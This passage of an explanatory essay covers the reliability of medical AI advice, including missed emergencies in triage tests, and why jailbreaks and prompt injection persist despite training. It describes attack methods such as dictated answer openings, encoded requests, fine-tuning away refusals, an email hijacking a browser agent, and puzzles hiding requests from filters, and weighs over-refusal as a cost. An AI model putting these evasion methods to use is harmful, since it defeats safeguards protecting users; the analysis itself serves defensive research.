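Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have scored about the same on both versions. This standard is too strict, because rejecting every option is harder than picking the best one. Doctors might also lose some marks on the changed questions, though the researchers did not test this. The differences between models are more convincing. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly, but on the changed questions DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 40.

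The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they might lose less than the older models did.

### Newer studies with real patients

The first loss that Bean and colleagues found seems partly avoidable. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant, assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models that had done badly on the changed exam questions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four had to ask follow-up questions to get more information.

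The researchers checked the results for 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional. They counted an assistant as correct if that diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. The four versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that didn't. It made no significant difference whether they followed the standard questions doctors learn in training or chose their own.

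The assistants' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions. Accuracy was 77.7% for Fitbit users and only slightly lower, at 72.6%, for a separate panel from the general US population, whose illnesses were significantly different.

These are encouraging results from an old model, but the participants reported the diagnoses themselves and may have got some wrong. Breda and colleagues also scored the assistant's list rather than what the participants concluded from it, so they didn't measure the second loss, which was the larger one in Bean's study.

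In a smaller study at a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the days before an urgent-care appointment (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

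The study had no control group, and its entry rules excluded many of the patients whose cases were most likely to be difficult. Everyone had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency. The researchers excluded patients with mental health problems or known pregnancies, and participants had to own a computer and speak English as their main language. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence for supervised interviews with similar patients, but not for unsupervised chatbot use at home by the general public.

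Giving the advice to a clinician instead of the patient doesn't guarantee better health either. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without a language model. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of cases with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The model did improve the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans that the officers recorded.

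Clinicians in Kenya also often left good advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most urgent warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%.

### Missed emergencies and the form of the answer

Average accuracy can hide the most dangerous errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested how well OpenAI's consumer health tool judged the urgency of 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion that the problem was minor. In 33 of 64 answers to emergencies (52%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

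The 64 answers covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test, ChatGPT Health made none of these errors in 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic cases but can fail when the urgency depends on how an illness is progressing.

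The 52% also depends on the prompt, which required one of four letters and ruled out clarifying questions, unlike ordinary use. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same emergencies to six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original prompt, but in 50% when they received the case in a patient's words and answered freely. In all of those free-text errors, the model advised seeing someone the same day, which the graders counted as the 24-to-48-hour option.

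The effect can also go the other way. With an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, three models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text answers, but none chose the matching letter more than 6 times in 25. The fall from 52% to 17% therefore doesn't establish progress, especially since the second team tested only one of the 16 versions of each case. On those basic versions, ChatGPT Health had made one error in four.

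Other evidence on newer models is mixed. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. An older reasoning model, o1-mini, did best with 74% accuracy, and newer models were no better overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate and consistent, but all three models underestimated urgency in some cases and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

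### Right once and right every time

The best evidence on the newest models comes from outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 sets of four close variants, with changed names, order or layout. The study asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate how often the model would answer all four variants in a set correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

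| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If their errors had been independent, a 3% error rate would have lowered that average to about 61% (0.97¹⁶), but the errors cluster, as successful attacks did in the injection tests.

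The stricter score counts failures from both randomness and distribution shift. A model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, or it may fail one variant every time and solve the other three. Across the 18 models, each kind of failure accounted for about half of the shortfall. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were almost all consistent, since it got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times.

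Even a consistent failure on one variant isn't always due to distribution shift, because that variant may be harder. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

These rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, with one try each, and nobody tested them on the variants. Nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle written medical questions.

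In about 8% of wrong answers, the model did make an error similar to the kind Bedi and colleagues were looking for. It solved the well-known version of a problem or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed the key condition.

### Why wrong answers go unnoticed

A successful injection often leaves a trace, such as an email the user never asked for, but only someone who already knows the right diagnosis can easily spot a wrong one. The model writes just as fluently about an unfamiliar case, because fluency doesn't depend on the medical content being correct.

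The explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then played down the danger, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". A reader might trust the conclusion more because the answer discussed the warning sign. One participant in Bean's study explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

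Models sometimes express doubt, but not reliably. On the questions they failed in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged or offered an alternative 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these rates don't show that a hedge is a useful warning.

The developer may not notice the problem either, because the exam score stays high. In several of Bean's scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

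Asking again helps users catch only random errors. Someone who repeated the question about the brain haemorrhage might have received both pieces of advice and realised something was wrong. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the user may take the repetition as confirmation.

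## Why training has not closed these routes

Developers knew about most of the failures in these cases and trained their models against them. Measured failure rates fell, in some tests by a factor of ten or more, but they seldom reached zero, and a stronger attacker or an unfamiliar kind of input often raised them again. Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why the failures persist. All five could be true at once, but further training would help more under some than under others.

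### One channel for instructions and data

When Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect such a fix.

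Suppose a website looks up customers by name. With a parameterised query, the programmer gives the database engine a complete command with a gap for the name, and supplies the name separately. The engine searches for whatever the visitor typed and can't run any of it as a command. This solution spread slowly. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and better default settings have since made it rare.

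A language model has no equivalent of the gap in a database query that is reserved for data, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C describes trained rankings and markers around untrusted text as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone with few privileges can induce to misuse its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable".

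In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) trace the problem to a model's first step, which converts each token into a list of numbers. The word "send" gets the same numbers in Ana's request as in the supplier's email. Later layers add information about context, including the role markers, so the two sets of numbers can come to differ, but how much depends on training.

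Ye and colleagues compared the role that markers assign to text with the role that four open-weight models register internally. They took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside the markers for tool results. Their probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text. Tokens further from the start of the input also registered less strongly as part of the system prompt, even inside the system prompt's own markers.

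Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and that they don't reliably track where text came from. This conclusion may be too strong for the newest models. The four models they probed have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and GPT-5.6 became more resistant even on types of task that OpenAI had excluded from its training.

Failure rates have changed a great deal while the channel has stayed the same, which is the best objection to this explanation. Claude Opus 5, for example, resists injection far better than Opus 4.8, although both receive trusted and untrusted text in one sequence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that an attacker can in principle forge any separation a model learns from content, though the separation can still work in practice. The shared channel therefore explains why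 developers can't guarantee resistance, but not how often a given model fails.

### Safety competes with the rest of training

Jailbreaks would remain possible even if a model could always identify who wrote each line, because users are allowed to give instructions. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes.

One is that safety competes with a model's other objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak sets the first two against the third. Wei and colleagues point to the training method on which OpenAI based GPT-4. In simplified form, it maximises

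(rating of the answers) − λ₁ × (distance from the earlier model) + λ₂ × (fit to ordinary text),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms. Only the ratings reward refusals. The other terms keep the model fluent and capable, but they also hold it close to its behaviour before safety training. A larger model trained in the same way would have the same conflict.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation, which arises because general training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The harmful requests in verse exploited this gap.

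To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried about 30 kinds of jailbreak on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. The leading early-2023 models GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused nearly all the requests in their plain form, but for every request, at least one jailbreak worked on each model. On GPT-4, an attack that dictated how the answer should begin worked for 22% of requests, but for only 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. The difference is only five requests, but competing objectives would predict it. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is more striking. GPT-4's greater ability to read a common text encoding made it more vulnerable to requests written that way. It gave harmful answers to 34% of them, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, mostly because it couldn't decode them.

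The researchers could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because both companies' models were proprietary. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds some support, reporting that a model can resist several attack techniques individually but fail when they are combined.

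Other work has changed the second explanation more. Several commercial models now resist harmful requests in rarer languages that would have worked on GPT-4, so developers can close particular gaps. Researchers have also found that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In those cases the model's detection of harm has generalised but its refusals have not, which may be an easier problem to fix.

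The evidence so far supports the prediction that scale alone would not help. The improvements of 2026 followed changes in safety training, and capable open-weight models such as Kimi K3 still failed in nearly all of Google DeepMind's injection scenarios.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A third explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from 2023, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started that version's answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look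 safe after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. The probability of the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model will almost never give this answer in an ordinary test. But if something gets the model past the first token, it will probably finish the answer.

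The usual training methods encourage this pattern. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer, so training does little to correct that part.

Qi and colleagues tried to correct this by training the model further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the examples, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. Where it gives two figures, they come from two sets of requests.

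| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies the start of the answer | 42% to 57%, depending on length | 3% to 5% |
| An automated search finds text to add to the request | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |
| The attacker changes how randomly the model picks words | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |

The model remained almost as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. But the automated search still succeeded almost one time in five, so shallow training can't be the only weakness.

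When Qi and colleagues trained a model that refused harmful requests on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The first few tokens of its answers changed most, which helps explain why anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals with so little training. Restricting changes to those tokens kept the rate below 5%. A company that lets customers adapt its models could impose this restriction, but nobody can impose it on people who have downloaded the weights.

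Later methods act further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced training in stages, which raised the average measured suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 with standard training to 9.0 across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer continues, although it appears mainly at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A safeguard that checks for this signal partway through could stop a harmful answer already under way.

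This explanation covers jailbreaks better than injections. An agent that receives an injection should usually ignore it and finish the user's task, so its response may contain no refusal, early or late. The direct evidence also comes from small models, and the leading companies don't publish enough about their training to show how far the explanation applies to their models.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

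Other researchers have tried to prove that some failures will remain whatever developers do. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training can make the weight α tiny, but they assume that it never reaches zero. They score sentences from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and assume that the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that each further sentence makes the two parts easier to tell apart, by at least β on average. Under these assumptions, some prompt shifts nearly all the weight to P₋ and brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

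(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that log 1/α is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 20, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. If further training made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. They also found signs that safety training raises β, which would mean that training makes the bad behaviour easier to single out as well as rarer, but they leave this as a conjecture.

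Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so these estimates come from separately trained models used in their place. The behaviours tested were agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can display in one sentence, unlike a long cyberattack. The strongest assumption is that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. Even if a suitable prompt exists, an attacker has to find it, place it where the model will receive it and get the result past any classifiers and permission checks, none of which the theorem covers.

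Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider filters outside the model. They start from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in some forbidden way, so no filter can recognise all malicious code. They concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" in practice, because real computers have limited memory and real models have limited inputs and outputs.

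Glukhov and colleagues' second proof does cover limited outputs. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and that the filter doesn't know which code the user has chosen. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded forbidden answer, so the filter has to either allow or block everything. They acknowledge that existing models may not be able to follow every such code. The proof also doesn't cover input filters, which might catch the user's explanation of the code. They also observe that a user can request harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden task in separate conversations, which is a more practical worry. Anthropic stores Claude Fable 5's traffic partly to investigate such attacks.

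*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes how to hide a harmful request from a filter in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to open. The paper constructs a model that has time to open the puzzle and follow the request, while a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt. This supports Wei and colleagues' earlier conclusion, from experiments, that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

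Ball and colleagues admit that their constructed model may be "contrived", but argue that flaws that first looked artificial have later led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016. Their proof applies only to filters that can't examine the model's internals, so it doesn't cover the probe in Fable 5's safeguards, which examines them.

Two proofs from 2026 deal with injection. One, *The Defense Trilemma*, covers defences that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. It shows that no such defence can leave every safe prompt unchanged and remove every unsafe one while also being continuous, meaning that similar prompts stay similar after rewriting. The result doesn't directly apply to a filter that replaces suspicious prompts with a refusal, because that change is abrupt and therefore not continuous.

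Pant and colleagues ask how reliably anything inside a model could tell trusted from untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the model represents both kinds of text identically and 1 if the representations never overlap. With TV = 0.99, the best possible classifier would be wrong 0.5% of the time. For a model's later layers, where training has had its effect, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and don't prove it. They also exclude designs in which software outside the model authorises tool calls, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

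None of these theorems gives a failure rate for a product. Many would hold whether a model obeyed one injection in a trillion or one in two. They are good reasons to distrust a vendor who promises that training or filtering alone will stop every attack, but they don't help a buyer choose between two models.

### What a test without failures can show

Testing has a limit of its own, which applies even if a model has no known weakness. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack worked on Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of 129 scenarios. Suppose these were independent random samples of the situations the product will face, and let p be the true share of vulnerable ones. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹²⁹. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

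(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 2.3%. This is the 95% upper bound. For n tests without a failure it is roughly 3/n, so a developer who wanted to show that fewer than one scenario in 10,000 was vulnerable would need about 30,000 clean tests. For one in a million, it would take three million. A new version of the model might need the whole series again.

The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the sample, but an attacker has reason to make them different. Random tests bound the average loss, R(P), while the attacker looks for the worst input, W(A). Google DeepMind's weaker attackers failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, and the same formula would have given an upper bound of about 3%. A stronger attacker then succeeded in 13 of them.

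Red-teamers, like attackers, look for the worst case instead of testing at random, so a clean result after a long, skilled search is better evidence than 129 random samples would be. But no formula converts the red-teamers' skill into a bound on p, and the result is weak evidence about what better attackers could find.

Random tests suit ordinary use much better. If Ana's firm checked 3,000 randomly chosen summaries and found no errors, it could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 0.1%, at least until the kind of mail it received changed.

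### The cost of refusing and ignoring more

Developers could reduce many of these failures by making models refuse more requests and ignore more of the instructions they find in documents, but both changes would make the models less useful.

The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how adding safety examples or giving them more weight often makes a model "overly safe", so that it refuses more and helps less. Claude v1.3, an early case, withstood every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and other kinds of jailbreak still worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo likewise refused more harmless requests after training against past-tense jailbreaks. Current models have no single over-refusal rate, because the rate depends on which harmless requests a tester chooses.

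Training an agent to resist injection can make it ignore instructions it should follow. A parameterised query works because the database never has to act on the customer's name. But Ana may ask her assistant to carry out the steps in her accountant's email, and a coding agent often has to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. Ye and colleagues argue that a model which can't tell who is speaking has to be suspicious of every dangerous-looking type of request, even when it comes from the user. If the model treats every upload as possible theft, it will sometimes refuse one that Ana wants, and so make the decision for her.

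A simple calculation shows when ignoring instructions is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that an instruction in a document is malicious, L the loss from obeying a malicious one, and c the cost of ignoring a legitimate one. Ignoring such instructions is the better policy if

qL > (1 − q)c.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the instructions a model finds in Ana's email is malicious, and ignoring a legitimate one wastes a dollar's worth of her time. Ignoring such an instruction is worthwhile only if an attack would cost her more than about $10,000. By that measure, the model should ignore a request to change a supplier's bank details but follow one to save a report in a particular format. A rule to always ignore or always follow emailed instructions would get one of these cases wrong. The model could ask Ana each time, but she may start to approve requests without checking them.

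### Can injection be solved, or only managed?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never eliminate it the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Those who disagree argue that a complete solution isn't needed, because attacks are succeeding less often and prompt injection is becoming an ordinary risk.

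OpenAI itself makes much of the case for this second view. Using an automated attacker, it found that a planted email could make its browser agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent's defences. It expects that finding such attacks before outsiders do will make them increasingly hard to carry out and reduce the risk in practice. Companies already accept a similar risk from employees, some of whom will always fall for a fraudulent email.

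The comparison with employees is imperfect because people differ, so a message that fools one may not fool the next. Thousands of companies, however, may run agents on the same model, and the Arena showed that attackers can often reuse an attack that has worked once. Even a message with a 0.2% chance of success would hijack about 200 agents if the attacker sent it to 100,000 mailboxes.

Whether 200 hijacked agents are tolerable depends on what each can do. If they can only mislabel an email, a company can correct the damage. If even one can publish software that millions of people install, a low hijacking rate isn't enough. The evidence supports treating injection as a manageable risk where the damage is small or reversible, but it doesn't yet support relying on a model's resistance where a single successful attack would be a disaster. People who call the problem unsolvable mostly make the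 same distinction. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

David C also recommends a rule from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Ana's assistant could summarise the supplier's email but couldn't open her files or send mail while working on it, because the supplier can't do those things either. She would lose some of the convenience she bought the assistant for. David C fears that many developers will avoid such losses and that prompt injection will go the way of SQL injection, with a decade of break-ins before safer designs become normal.
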